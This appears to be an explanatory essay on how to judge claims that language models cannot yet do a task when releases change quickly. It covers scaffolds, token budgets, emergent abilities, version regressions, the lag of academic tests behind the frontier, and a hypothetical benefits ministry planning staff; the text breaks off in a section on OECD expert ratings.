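# Assessing what language models cannot yet do while their capabilities change between releases

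## What it means to say a language model cannot yet do something

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. Its developers train it by running enormous amounts of text through a mathematical function and adjusting the function's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well what comes next. The trained function takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Other software picks one, adds it to the list and runs the function again. Repeating this process produces summaries, translations and computer code. Models with a reasoning mode also write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

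Governments, schools and employers want to know what language models cannot do, but the answer can become outdated within months because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep releasing new ones. A release is a version of a model that a developer makes available under a name and a date. The frontier is the set of the most capable models available at a given date, so the term refers to different models at different times.

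People always use a language model as part of a larger system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. Anyone who tests a model must also choose what surrounds it. These choices make up the configuration, which includes whether the reasoning mode is on, which tools the model has, how the prompt is worded, the token budget (how much text the model may read and write during an attempt), and the scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools, keep notes and work in many steps). Two people who test the same release with different configurations can get very different results.

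### Scores and capabilities

Most claims about what models can do start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One example is CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code. Princeton University's HAL leaderboard publishes the scores, and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, has three. The leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 High (November 2025)* lists 31.11% with one scaffold and 42.22% with another, CORE-Agent. Its page on *Claude Code*, Anthropic's own scaffold for programming work, lists 77.78%. The model's weights were the same in all three cases. The maintainers also corrected a few grading errors by marking those tasks by hand and, as they report on the page *CORE-Bench Hard*, declared the benchmark solved. An official who had read 42% as "this model fails at most reproduction work"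 would have mistaken the effects of the scaffold and the grading errors for a limit of the model.

The official was asking about a capability. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried", and they spell out what trying could mean for a program. They use the example of Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He makes mistakes in a badly lit room, but he still has the ability. A model's score likewise records how it performed under the test conditions, and it can be low even when the model has the capability.

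High scores need the same caution. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Siegel and Narayanan, 2026) re-examines CORE-Bench Hard after its accuracy figures had stopped being informative. It argues that accuracy alone does not show whether agents take shortcuts, how reliable they are, or how much of the result is due to the scaffold.

A statement that a model *cannot* do something depends on the level of its score, which can be far too low even when the ranking of models is fairly stable. Testing every model with the same scaffold is therefore not enough to support such a statement, although the better model will sometimes still come out ahead. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how far different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models. Agreement was high on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852, and low on OnlineMind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, at 0.151, with wide margins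 of error on both figures. Yet on CORE-Bench Hard, a change of scaffold nearly doubled one model's score.

A buyer who will run only one finished product, including its scaffold, can test that product and accept the score as it is, because the configuration tested is the one they will run. A planner looking several years ahead cannot do this, because there is no fixed product to test.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

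Harding and Sharadin suggest that people who work with models already use a rough definition of ability, by which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds in at least one configuration. They think the definition needs tightening, for a reason discussed below. Under the rough definition, a tester can show that a model has an ability by finding one such configuration, but showing that it lacks the ability would require ruling out every configuration, including those nobody has thought of.

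Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but a failure sets no upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of the model. They cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark of software flaws, on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of flaw. When a project called Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

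A failure can come from the model, the test, or how much effort the testers made. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, collect cases where the test was at fault. To test whether a model has grasped English grammar, researchers can show it "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and ask it to reply with the number of the better sentence. They can also skip the question and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences. The direct comparison often gives better results, because the first method also tests whether the model can judge grammar explicitly, which is a different skill. In another case, people had outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When a later researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as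 well as the people or better.

A test can make a model look less capable than it is simply by setting too low a token limit. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 19.5 on a test of school mathematics with a limit of 192 tokens and 78.0 with a limit of 768. At the lower limit, it ran out of room before it had finished its working. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that a fixed token budget can understate newer models' abilities more than older ones', because newer models make better use of large budgets. Keeping an old test procedure for the sake of comparability can therefore lead evaluators to conclude wrongly, and more often with newer models, that a model cannot do something.

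*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) states that passing a single test does not establish a capacity, and Harding and Sharadin show why with a simple example. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will correctly answer 23 plus 34, but this is no evidence that it can add. They also discuss BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as saying yes when the two sentences shared enough words, and its performance fell when researchers wrote examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer. A model may also pass a test because its training text included the questions and answers.

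These objections qualify the asymmetry but do not remove it. A success counts once somebody has checked the output against a proper standard, made sure the model could not have copied the answer, and repeated the task often enough to rule out luck. Those checks take effort but can be finished, whereas the list of untried configurations is endless. A verified success still covers only tasks like those in the test. Barnett and Thiergart note that a model that scores 60% on a set of standard questions will probably score about 60% on further questions from that set, but that real work is not drawn from it.

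Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks a capability. That seems right for a model that might one day act against its developers' wishes. But they allow that when the concern is misuse by people, testers need only consider what people could get the model to do. Most public decisions resemble the misuse case. An employer needs to know what a competent supplier could get the model to do, not the model's ultimate limit, so a failure that persists despite a supplier's best effort is real evidence for the employer.

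A finding of inability is a modest negative result. It is a dated statement that named models, in a stated configuration, do not reach a stated success rate on a stated task. Every part of that statement is necessary. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capability, treats a claim that omits how the testers drew out the model's performance as "just a claim about a testing configuration". *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls for even more detail, including the rule software uses to extract the answer from the model's text, because two such rules can give the same text different scores.

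### Four statements that share the word "cannot"

A hypothetical ministry decides appeals against refused benefits. A caseworker needs eight hours to read a file, find the rules that apply, weigh the evidence and draft a decision. Before setting staffing for five years, the ministry asks whether language models can draft correct decisions. If it wrongly believes that they cannot, it will hire and train people for work that is about to change. The opposite mistake would deprive people with a good case of money they live on. An employee has tried a model on a few old files, and the drafts were bad.

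Four different sentences could now appear in the memo to the minister.

| Statement | What it covers | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|
| This model failed this test | One release, one configuration, one set of files | Only a mistake in the test or its marking |
| This model cannot do the task | One release in every configuration | A better prompt or scaffold, or a larger token budget |
| No current model can | Every release available on that date, in every configuration | Success by any of them, including one that nobody tested |
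| No language model will | Every release, present and future | A single success at any time |

In the constructed example, the ministry has evidence only for the top row of the table. Each row below it adds another "every" to the claim and so requires more evidence. In practice, claims tend to get broader as people repeat them, even without new evidence. A tester reports that the drafts were bad, someone summarizes this as "the model cannot draft decisions", and the minister hears that AI cannot do casework.

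Testing can lend some support to the third statement if the testers cover the frontier and try hard, though the next release may put it out of date. Testing cannot support the fourth, because nobody can test a model that does not exist. Barnett and Thiergart regard even forecasts of particular capabilities as unreliable, because the early signs that testers look for may appear only when the skill does, or not at all. Only an argument from principle could support the claim that language models will never do something, and such arguments can be narrower than they sound. Millière and Rathkopf cite one based on a mathematical proof that transformers, the design behind most current language models, cannot in a single pass through the network solve many problems that require step-by-step reasoning. The proof is valid, but it limits only models set up to answer at once. A model that writes out intermediate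 steps makes many passes, and in theory each one extends what it can compute.

### Who acts on these statements

Schools and labour planners mostly rely on the third statement. A teacher who sets an essay because "AI can't do this one" is making a claim about every model a pupil can use at home. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could not yet handle the range of complex tasks and long-term planning needed to automate many jobs fully. Anyone who plans a three-year training course around that claim needs it to stay true until the students graduate. Bengio and colleagues did not say it would. They used evidence published before December 2025 and call their review a static snapshot.

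Developers of frontier models rely on the second statement when they decide how to release a model. Several of them name in advance capabilities that would be too dangerous without safeguards, such as helping a person with basic technical training to make a biological weapon. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how developers test for these capabilities. They may check that a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older one already judged safe, or test whether it can guide novices through the laboratory skills that experts regard as the main obstacle. If the capability seems absent, the developer may conclude that the model needs no extra safeguards. If the capability is in fact present, the model is then released without the safeguards it needs. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several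 companies added safeguards to new models solely because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

In regulation, a claim that a language model cannot yet do something can help decide which rules apply. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk as "risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". A developer who argues that its model carries no such risk may therefore have to argue that the model lacks those capabilities. A regulator who accepts a low score as proof lets the developer's choice of configuration decide whether the model is judged to lack them.

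The ministry in the constructed example needs something that none of the four statements supplies. "No current model can" is too short-lived for a five-year staffing plan, and "no language model will" is beyond anyone's evidence. It needs a finding of inability with a date on it, an estimate of how long the finding will last, and a plan for replacing it. To get there it has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

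1. Why might a model that drafts appeals badly today do it well two releases from now, and why might some parts of the job improve much later than others?
2. Which of the assessments already in the ministry's files still hold?
3. How hard must testers try before a bad draft counts as evidence against the model?
4. Which test cases will still separate good models from better ones in three years, when the best may get nearly everything right on today's tests?
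5. How can the ministry compare a release that it tests this year with one that it tests in year four?
6. When might models reach eight-hour casework if the present trend continues, and on what date or event must the ministry test again?
7. Who should do this work, and how much can the ministry take from official assessment programmes that already exist?
8. What may the ministry then tell the minister that models cannot do, and until when?

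## Why skills change unevenly from one release to the next

A model that drafts benefit appeals badly can learn to draft them well in four ways, each of which improves some skills more than others. Its developer can train the next version with more computation, or on tasks chosen to teach a particular skill. Its users, even those who have never trained a model, can let it compute for longer on each case or build better software around it.

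### Four causes of change

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Developers raise it by enlarging the network or training it on more text. As scale grows, the probability that models give to the right next token improves along a smooth, predictable curve, as *Agentic Large Language Models* describes. Because the training text covers subjects as different as law, chemistry and cookery, the gains tend to be broad. A model's size can be a poor guide to them. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) tested 19 models on puzzles that take several steps to solve, and Qwen2.5-14B beat EXAONE3.5-32B, which has more than twice as many weights. The paper attributes this to the smaller model having trained on three times as many tokens.

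Reinforcement learning usually comes after that first stage. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The gains depend on which tasks developers select. Mathematics and coding problems suit the method because software can check the answers. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, links the multi-step work of reasoning models to large-scale training of this kind, together with search at the time of use. In the constructed ministry example, a program can check whether a draft cites a regulation that was in force on the right date, but it can't easily check whether the draft weighed a doctor's letter fairly. The second skill may well improve later, unless a developer pays experts to grade such drafts.

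A model can use more computation at the time of use by reasoning longer before it answers, attempting the same case several times, or working for hours instead of minutes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models make better use of large token budgets than older ones, so the same extra computation can help one release a great deal and its predecessor hardly at all. A model can also waste the extra time. In *AUTOLAB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 36 tasks, each allowing between two and twelve hours to improve a program or training recipe that already worked, but poorly. DeepSeek V4 Pro made 12 attempts across the four tasks that involve programming graphics chips. In nine of them, it spent so long reasoning between actions that it took fewer than ten before time ran out.

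The fourth cause is the scaffold. Xu and colleagues ran four of their models on 25 of the tasks with three different scaffolds. Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 out of 1 with one scaffold and 0.64 with another. The better scaffold also came with a prompt that told the model not to submit its first working version, and each attempt cost about $2.05 instead of $0.40, so the gain reflects the software, the prompt and the extra spending together. Compared with the benchmark's standard scaffold, this combination raised the scores of MiMo V2.5 by 0.20 and DeepSeek V4 Flash by 0.13, but lowered GPT-5.4's by 0.03. Xu and colleagues suggest that models that are worse at solving a problem in one attempt gain more from trial and error.

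Time-of-use computation and scaffolds can change what a model does without a new release. A supplier could sell the ministry a better scaffold for a model the ministry had already tested and rejected, and the old finding would no longer describe the product. The first two causes change the weights, so they normally arrive with a new version and a new name, but the developer of a hosted service can replace the model without changing the name. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) cites a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is. Updates by its operator changed researchers' earlier results, including the order in which they had ranked models.

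### How small gains add up to sudden ones

A model can go from usually failing at long tasks to usually completing them, even though no single skill has changed much. Suppose a task has 20 steps, every step must be right, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of completing the task is *p*²⁰, which is 12% when *p* is 90% and 82% when *p* is 99%.

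| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of completing a 20-step task without an error rises from about 12% to 82%, or about 6.7 times, assuming the steps are independent. As per-step success improves, scores on longer tasks stay close to zero for longer and then climb more steeply. This is one reason the same release can look like a small improvement on short questions and a very large one on tasks that take a day.

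Real work does not follow the formula exactly. Errors are not independent, since a caseworker who misreads the date of a decision on page one may get everything after it wrong. People and models can also catch their mistakes. A model that is right 90% of the time at each step, but notices and repairs half of its errors, is in effect right 95% of the time, and it finishes a 20-step task in 36% of attempts instead of 12%. Learning to check its own work could therefore greatly improve a model's performance on long tasks while barely changing its scores on single questions. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that a model's final result depended more on its persistence in measuring and revising than on the quality of its first attempt. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 cut a program's running time from about 750 milliseconds to 18 over 44 rounds of testing and editing, in roughly 40 minutes. GPT-5.4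 made little progress on the same task, and it generally tended to stop early with much of its time unused.

In the constructed example, suppose the ministry marks drafts only as correct or incorrect, and 12% are correct. The minister would probably conclude that the technology is years away from being useful. If the ministry had also marked the steps in each draft and found 90% of them right, the technology would look one good release away from being useful.

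### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers first argued about sudden gains when they compared small models with large ones. In June 2022 Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across several sciences, reports that they defined emergent abilities as those that larger models have and smaller ones lack. In the tests they discussed, the prompt contained a few worked examples, and models scored no better than chance up to a certain scale and far better beyond it. Multi-step reasoning was one ability that seemed to emerge this way. If this was right, testing small models would give no warning of what larger ones could do.

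Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of scoring rule might create the appearance of sudden jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only for exact matches, so a model that got four digits of a five-digit sum right scored zero, the same as a model that got none right. When the researchers used a graded measure instead, such as the probability the model gave to each correct token, scores rose steadily instead of jumping. The table above shows the same effect with steps instead of tokens.

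Later work has narrowed the disagreement but not ended it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a reply by Du and colleagues, who compared models by their pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) instead of their size. They still found a tipping point under graded measures, so on their account some of the jumps are real. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that graded measures smooth away some jumps but that others remain. One sign of this is that training runs that differ only in their random starting point can fall into two groups, one with the skill and one without it.

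Other explanations concern the test rather than the skill. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports the argument that larger models are simply better at learning from examples in a prompt and benefit more from later training in following instructions. A model that has just learned to use worked examples would seem to gain dozens of abilities at once.

The Korean puzzles offer a more direct test of compounding. Models scored near zero up to a certain amount of training compute and then improved abruptly. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* left out the five best models, fitted a trend to the rest, and used it to predict how the best ones would do at each step. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last, which in one set of puzzles was a simple division. Division isn't generally considered an emergent ability, so the paper suggests that errors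 had accumulated over the earlier steps. That is plausible, but if compounding were the only cause, the predictions should become less accurate gradually, not fail suddenly at the last step. The comparison also uses only a handful of strong models and one benchmark. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

A sudden jump in correct decisions matters to the ministry whatever the scoring rule, since a claimant whose appeal goes wrong at the last step gains nothing from the earlier steps being right. The dispute is relevant to whether the ministry could have seen the jump coming. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right about a task, marking the individual steps will show progress months or years before finished drafts do. If the task has a tipping point of the kind Du and colleagues describe, the step scores may be just as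 flat until the change comes. Nobody can reliably tell beforehand which kind a task is. Marking the steps takes little extra work once someone is marking the drafts, so it is worth doing in either case, but flat step scores are only weak evidence that no jump is coming.

### One general ability or many separate ones

When a new release does better at mathematics and programming, should the ministry expect it to do better at appeals as well? The most useful evidence is how scores on different benchmarks move together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models,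 then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on.

The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that scores high on it tends to do well at everything from graduate-level science questions to repairing software. The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant when Epoch AI compared it with random data of the same shape. Its weights were positive for tests of operating a computer and doing office work, and negative for tests of understanding video and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title includes the word "Claudiness".

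Epoch AI offers two readings of the large first component. On the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything, including skills nobody set out to train. On the "contingent" reading, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one. Scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers have the money to build them. If so, a skill that no developer works on would stay roughly where it is, however fast the index rises.

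AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human and could do nothing else, fits the contingent reading. Early language models fit the deep one, because they learned only to predict web text and soon overtook specialised programs on one language task after another. The benchmark data cannot settle the matter because scores would rise together under either reading. The second component is slight evidence for the contingent reading, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Epoch AI does not regard this as strong evidence. It gives more weight to developers' spending on training environments for particular industries, which would be odd if general improvement made those environments unnecessary, but it adds that skills learned in them may also transfer widely.

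Outsiders cannot test whether untrained skills improve along with the rest, because they do not know what developers trained on and so cannot tell which skills are untrained. Epoch AI also suspects that tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention than others, which would distort any collection of unusual tests.

The half-of-variance figure needs some caution. Few models have a score on every benchmark, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar models. The highest- and lowest-ranked models it lists are also no newer than GPT-5, released in August 2025. A larger problem is that the models were released at different times. On a separate page, Epoch AI compares how benchmarks rank the models they have in common. Across 17 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The page's summary gives 0.79 for benchmarks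 of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, but a later paragraph swaps those two figures. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, so some of the agreement only reflects newer models being better than old ones.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove that effect. Across 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. After he subtracted the part of each score that the release date predicted, it accounted for 77%. So models that are good for their age at one thing tend to be good for their age at others, at least on these five tests. That still fits both readings, since a developer with more money than its rivals can pay for more of everything.

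Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and Krakauer calls his results provisional. He also points out that most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated once the general factor is removed, with an average of −0.24. However, removing a component that weights five tests almost equally automatically pushes the average to about −0.25. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics remained correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with short programming tasks. Developers may have begun to prioritize different groups of skills, which would explain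 this pattern, but 19 models are too few to confirm it.

In the constructed example, a rising index is therefore weak evidence about how well models draft appeals. If the deep reading is right, the ministry can expect drafts to improve with each generation of models. If the contingent reading is right, improvement depends on whether somebody is paying to train models on administrative law. The ministry cannot tell from published scores which reading is right, so it will have to test the models on appeals.

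### What a new version can lose

A new version can score better overall and still get worse at something. To see this, researchers have to compare two versions question by question, or at least topic by topic.

In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a method that divides a benchmark into small groups of similar questions. A language model proposes ways to split the questions by what they demand, and a formula keeps the splits that best separate consistent successes from consistent failures and one model from another. They applied the method to 3,000 questions from DROP, a reading test whose answers often require counting or arithmetic. The overall scores of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 differed by only 0.7 points, but GPT-5.4 scored 41.2 points lower on computation with large numbers and did better at picking out people and places from a text.

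The 41.2-point difference may rest on very few questions. Chen and colleagues state a minimum group size of 100 but do not give the size of this group. A difference of 7 questions out of 17 would give 41.2 points, and 2 out of 17 would give 11.8, another difference in the same comparison. Elsewhere in the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 77.8% on contract law and GPT-5.4 scores 88.9%, which would be a gap of one question if there were nine. Chance is also harder to rule out than if someone had picked the arithmetic group in advance, because the method searched for groups on which models differ and this is the largest gap in the comparison. The researchers ran both versions at their default settings, so a change in the defaults could look like a change in skill. The result is a good reason to retest arithmetic when moving from one version to the other, but it is a poor estimate of how much arithmetic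 got worse.

Yu and colleagues worked with far more data. They had models grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well a passage of text answers a search query, and compared each grade with a human one. They kept the prompts fixed and changed only the model, through successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama. Between Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 3.5 Flash Lite, exact agreement with the human grades rose on both datasets under a prompt called UMBRELA, but 5.7% of the judgements went from right to wrong.

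The change from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was much more disruptive. With UMBRELA, exact agreement fell from 55.8% to 35.6% on the first dataset and from 60.3% to 38.7% on the second. Yu and colleagues report that 28.0% of judgements were lost and describe this as a share of those the older model had got right. It must be a share of all judgements, since otherwise agreement could not have fallen by about 21 points. This means the newer model got wrong almost half of the judgements the older one had got right. With a different prompt, which breaks the judgement into a list of set questions, the same change of model raised exact agreement on both datasets, so the decline was specific to UMBRELA's instructions rather than a general loss of skill at judging relevance.

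Small losses, such as the 2.3% between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, may be partly random. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs three times on one dataset, and overall agreement varied by less than 0.1 percentage points, but individual judgements may have varied more because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average. They did not repeat the GPT runs, but a fall of about 21 points on both datasets is too large for random variation to explain. The scoring is also strict. If a human graded a passage 2 and the model moves from a 2 to a 3, that counts as losing a correct judgement, even if most readers would accept either grade.

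There is less evidence on longer tasks. Xu and colleagues compared four older models with their successors on their 36-task benchmark, with three attempts at each task.

| Older version → newer version | Average score, older | Average score, newer |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2 Pro → V2.5 Pro | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 → K2.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| MiniMax M2.5 → M2.7 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus → 3.6 Plus | 0.37 | 0.27 |

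Scores on the same task varied between attempts, with a typical standard deviation of about 0.15 for three of the newer models and 0.19 for Kimi K2.6. If the older versions varied about as much, the average difference between two versions over 36 tasks, with three attempts each, has an uncertainty of 0.02 to 0.03. MiniMax's gain could easily be due to chance, but Qwen's fall is several times too large for that, at least on these tasks. Results for single categories are much less certain. MiMo's score fell from 0.27 to 0.18 on the graphics-chip tasks while its overall score improved, but there are only four such tasks, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

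Qwen 3.6 Plus scored zero on all 12 attempts at the graphics-chip tasks, where its predecessor had averaged 0.25. It may still be able to program graphics chips. Across the whole benchmark, Xu and colleagues place it among the models that most often failed by running out of time before submitting anything, and on one task it discarded a good solution after wrongly concluding that the rules forbade it. A new version can lose a skill in practice because it manages its time worse, in which case a different scaffold might restore the skill.

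A new release can be worse than its predecessor at some tasks, so the ministry cannot assume, without checking, that it will succeed where the old version did. The ministry also cannot conclude from the newest version's failure at a task that every older version would fail too, since the only model that is good at that task may be last year's.

### How often the frontier changes

The lead on the ECI changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, or about once every seven weeks, according to Epoch AI's 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead. That count excludes releases that never took the lead. Yu and colleagues note that Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, 3.5 to 3.8, within three and a half months in 2026.

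A new model can take the lead without a jump in any particular skill. It may be ahead by very little, and it may be worse than the old leader at the task in question. But after each change, a claim that no current model can do a task covers a new model that nobody has tested on it. If the ministry in the constructed example needs six months to select the files, run the tests and have caseworkers mark the drafts, it should expect the lead to change three or four times before the memo reaches the minister.

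## Checking how far an existing assessment is out of date

The ministry in the constructed example already has a folder of evidence containing journal articles, a consultant's report and a newspaper cutting headed "AI fails at legal reasoning". Newer models may be more capable than any the folder covers. Repeating all the tests would take years, but a careful reader can often work out in half an hour how much of each claim still holds. The reader will find that many of the claims were narrower than their titles suggested even when they were published.

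### Reading a claim that AI cannot do something

The reader needs to know which model the researchers tested and how they configured it, when its developer released it, when the test took place, and which models were the best available at the time. The reader then narrows the claim to what those facts support.

| What to find | Where to look | What to do if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and release date | Methods section; the developer's release notes | Treat a bare "ChatGPT" as unknown, since the name has covered many models |
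| Date of the test | Methods section | Take the period between the model's release and the first public draft |
| Configuration | Methods section, appendix, published code | Assume nothing about reasoning mode, tools or scaffold |
| Frontier on the test date and today | A public index such as the ECI | Compare release dates, which are a cruder guide |
| Which models the claim covers | Title, abstract, press coverage | Read "AI" or "language models" as a claim about all of them |

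The date on a paper can be earlier or later than the tests it reports. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning problems for language models, first appeared in June 2022, but its current text gives results for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so those results must come from a revision. A journal article is more often dated later than its tests, which may have finished a year before it came out.

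Suppose that one article in the constructed folder, "Language models cannot decide welfare appeals", appeared in a law journal in March 2026. It reports a test of GPT-4o mini on 40 files with a single prompt, and mentions neither tools nor a test date. The test must have taken place in the 14 months between July 2024, when OpenAI released the model, and September 2025, when a first draft of the article was posted. GPT-4o mini was never the best model available in that period, because OpenAI was already selling the stronger GPT-4o when it released GPT-4o mini, and GPT-5 was also on sale by the end.

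After the cuts, the claim is that GPT-4o mini, with one prompt and apparently no tools, got most of 40 appeals wrong at some time between July 2024 and September 2025. This describes one cheap model in one configuration, while the title covers all models, including future ones. The article may still be useful to the ministry, which can run the same test on a current model if it can get the 40 files and the marking scheme from the authors.

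The shorter claim does not rule out the longer one, since GPT-5 might have failed on the same files. The reader has learned only that the article contains no evidence about GPT-5.

### How far published tests lag behind the frontier

*Frontier Lag*, the audit of academic papers, applied a similar reading to a whole literature. It searched OpenAlex, an index of scholarly publications, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 with words such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT", and found 112,303 candidates. It kept 18,574 that measured how well a named model did at a practical task, many of them in medicine. A language model sorted the papers, and two people labelled a sample by hand to check the sorting.

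For each paper, the audit subtracted the ECI score of the strongest model tested from that of the strongest model available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by 4.07 points a year while the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year, so the models in these papers improved at about two-thirds of the frontier's pace. In the first quarter of 2026, the most common main model in newly published papers was still GPT-4o, released in May 2024.

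Part of the gap comes from time and part from researchers choosing a cheaper model when the same developer already offered a better one. Readers also often cannot tell what the researchers did, a problem the gap does not capture. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts made clear whether it was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. That estimate is corrected for the sorting model's mistakes, and it would be 50.2% or 58.6% if the audit had relied on only one of its two human coders, depending on which one.

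The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on a guess about test dates. Most papers give no test date, so the audit used a date 180 days before publication. Changing that date changes which frontier model is used for comparison.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days (the audit's main figure) | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
| No assumption: the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model | 3.52 |

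The gap may be so much smaller among the 746 papers that give a test date because 180 days is too short a guess for the rest. The figure approximates the time that journals take from submission to publication, but researchers run their tests before they submit. If the real delay was closer to a year, the models in the undated papers were also only three or four points behind when the researchers used them. Researchers who record the date may also be more careful in general and choose better models. They are not a random sample, since 28% of the medical papers gave a date and only 5% of those on coding did. Applying the 180-day guess to the 746 papers, as if their dates were unknown, would help to separate the two explanations. If their gap then rose to about 10 points, the guess would be the main cause of the difference. Both probably contribute, and I would not quote 10.45 points as the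 distance on the day of the test without the smaller figure beside it.

For someone who has to decide whether to rely on a paper, though, the smaller figure is little comfort. An earlier test date puts the model closer to the frontier of its day, but it also leaves more time for the frontier to move before anybody reads the result. On the day of publication, the median paper was about 15 points behind in either case. The distance keeps growing afterwards:

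gap today = gap on the test date + rise of the frontier since then

At 12.5 points a year, the second term grows by about one point a month. An assessment done 18 months ago on the best model in the world at the time is now about 19 points behind, which is more than the 16.3-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude Opus 4.

The audit does not show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, because it repeated none of their tests. It warns that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". A model 19 points higher on a general index may still draft appeals badly, for the reasons given in the previous section. The audit also found no sign that outdated models were behind the pessimistic papers in particular. The gap was 0.29 points smaller for papers with negative conclusions than for papers with positive ones, and the margin of error includes zero, so a reader who discounts old failures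 for their age should examine old successes just as closely.

The estimate of the gap has other weaknesses. The two human coders agreed on a paper's main model in only 72% of cases. The audit's protocol required it to stop at that level of agreement, but it continued and replaced the coders' choice with a mechanical rule. Other ways of choosing the main model give medians from 10.45 to 14.01, so the lag seems real, but its exact size seems uncertain. The project also offers a free web tool that estimates the gap for a single paper from its DOI (its permanent identifier).

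### The OECD's ratings of AI on an adult skills test

A government can also ask experts what AI in general can do, without testing any particular model. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked 11 computer scientists in 2016 and 11 in 2021 whether AI could answer each question in its Survey of Adult Skills, a test of everyday reading and arithmetic. The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) reports the second round.

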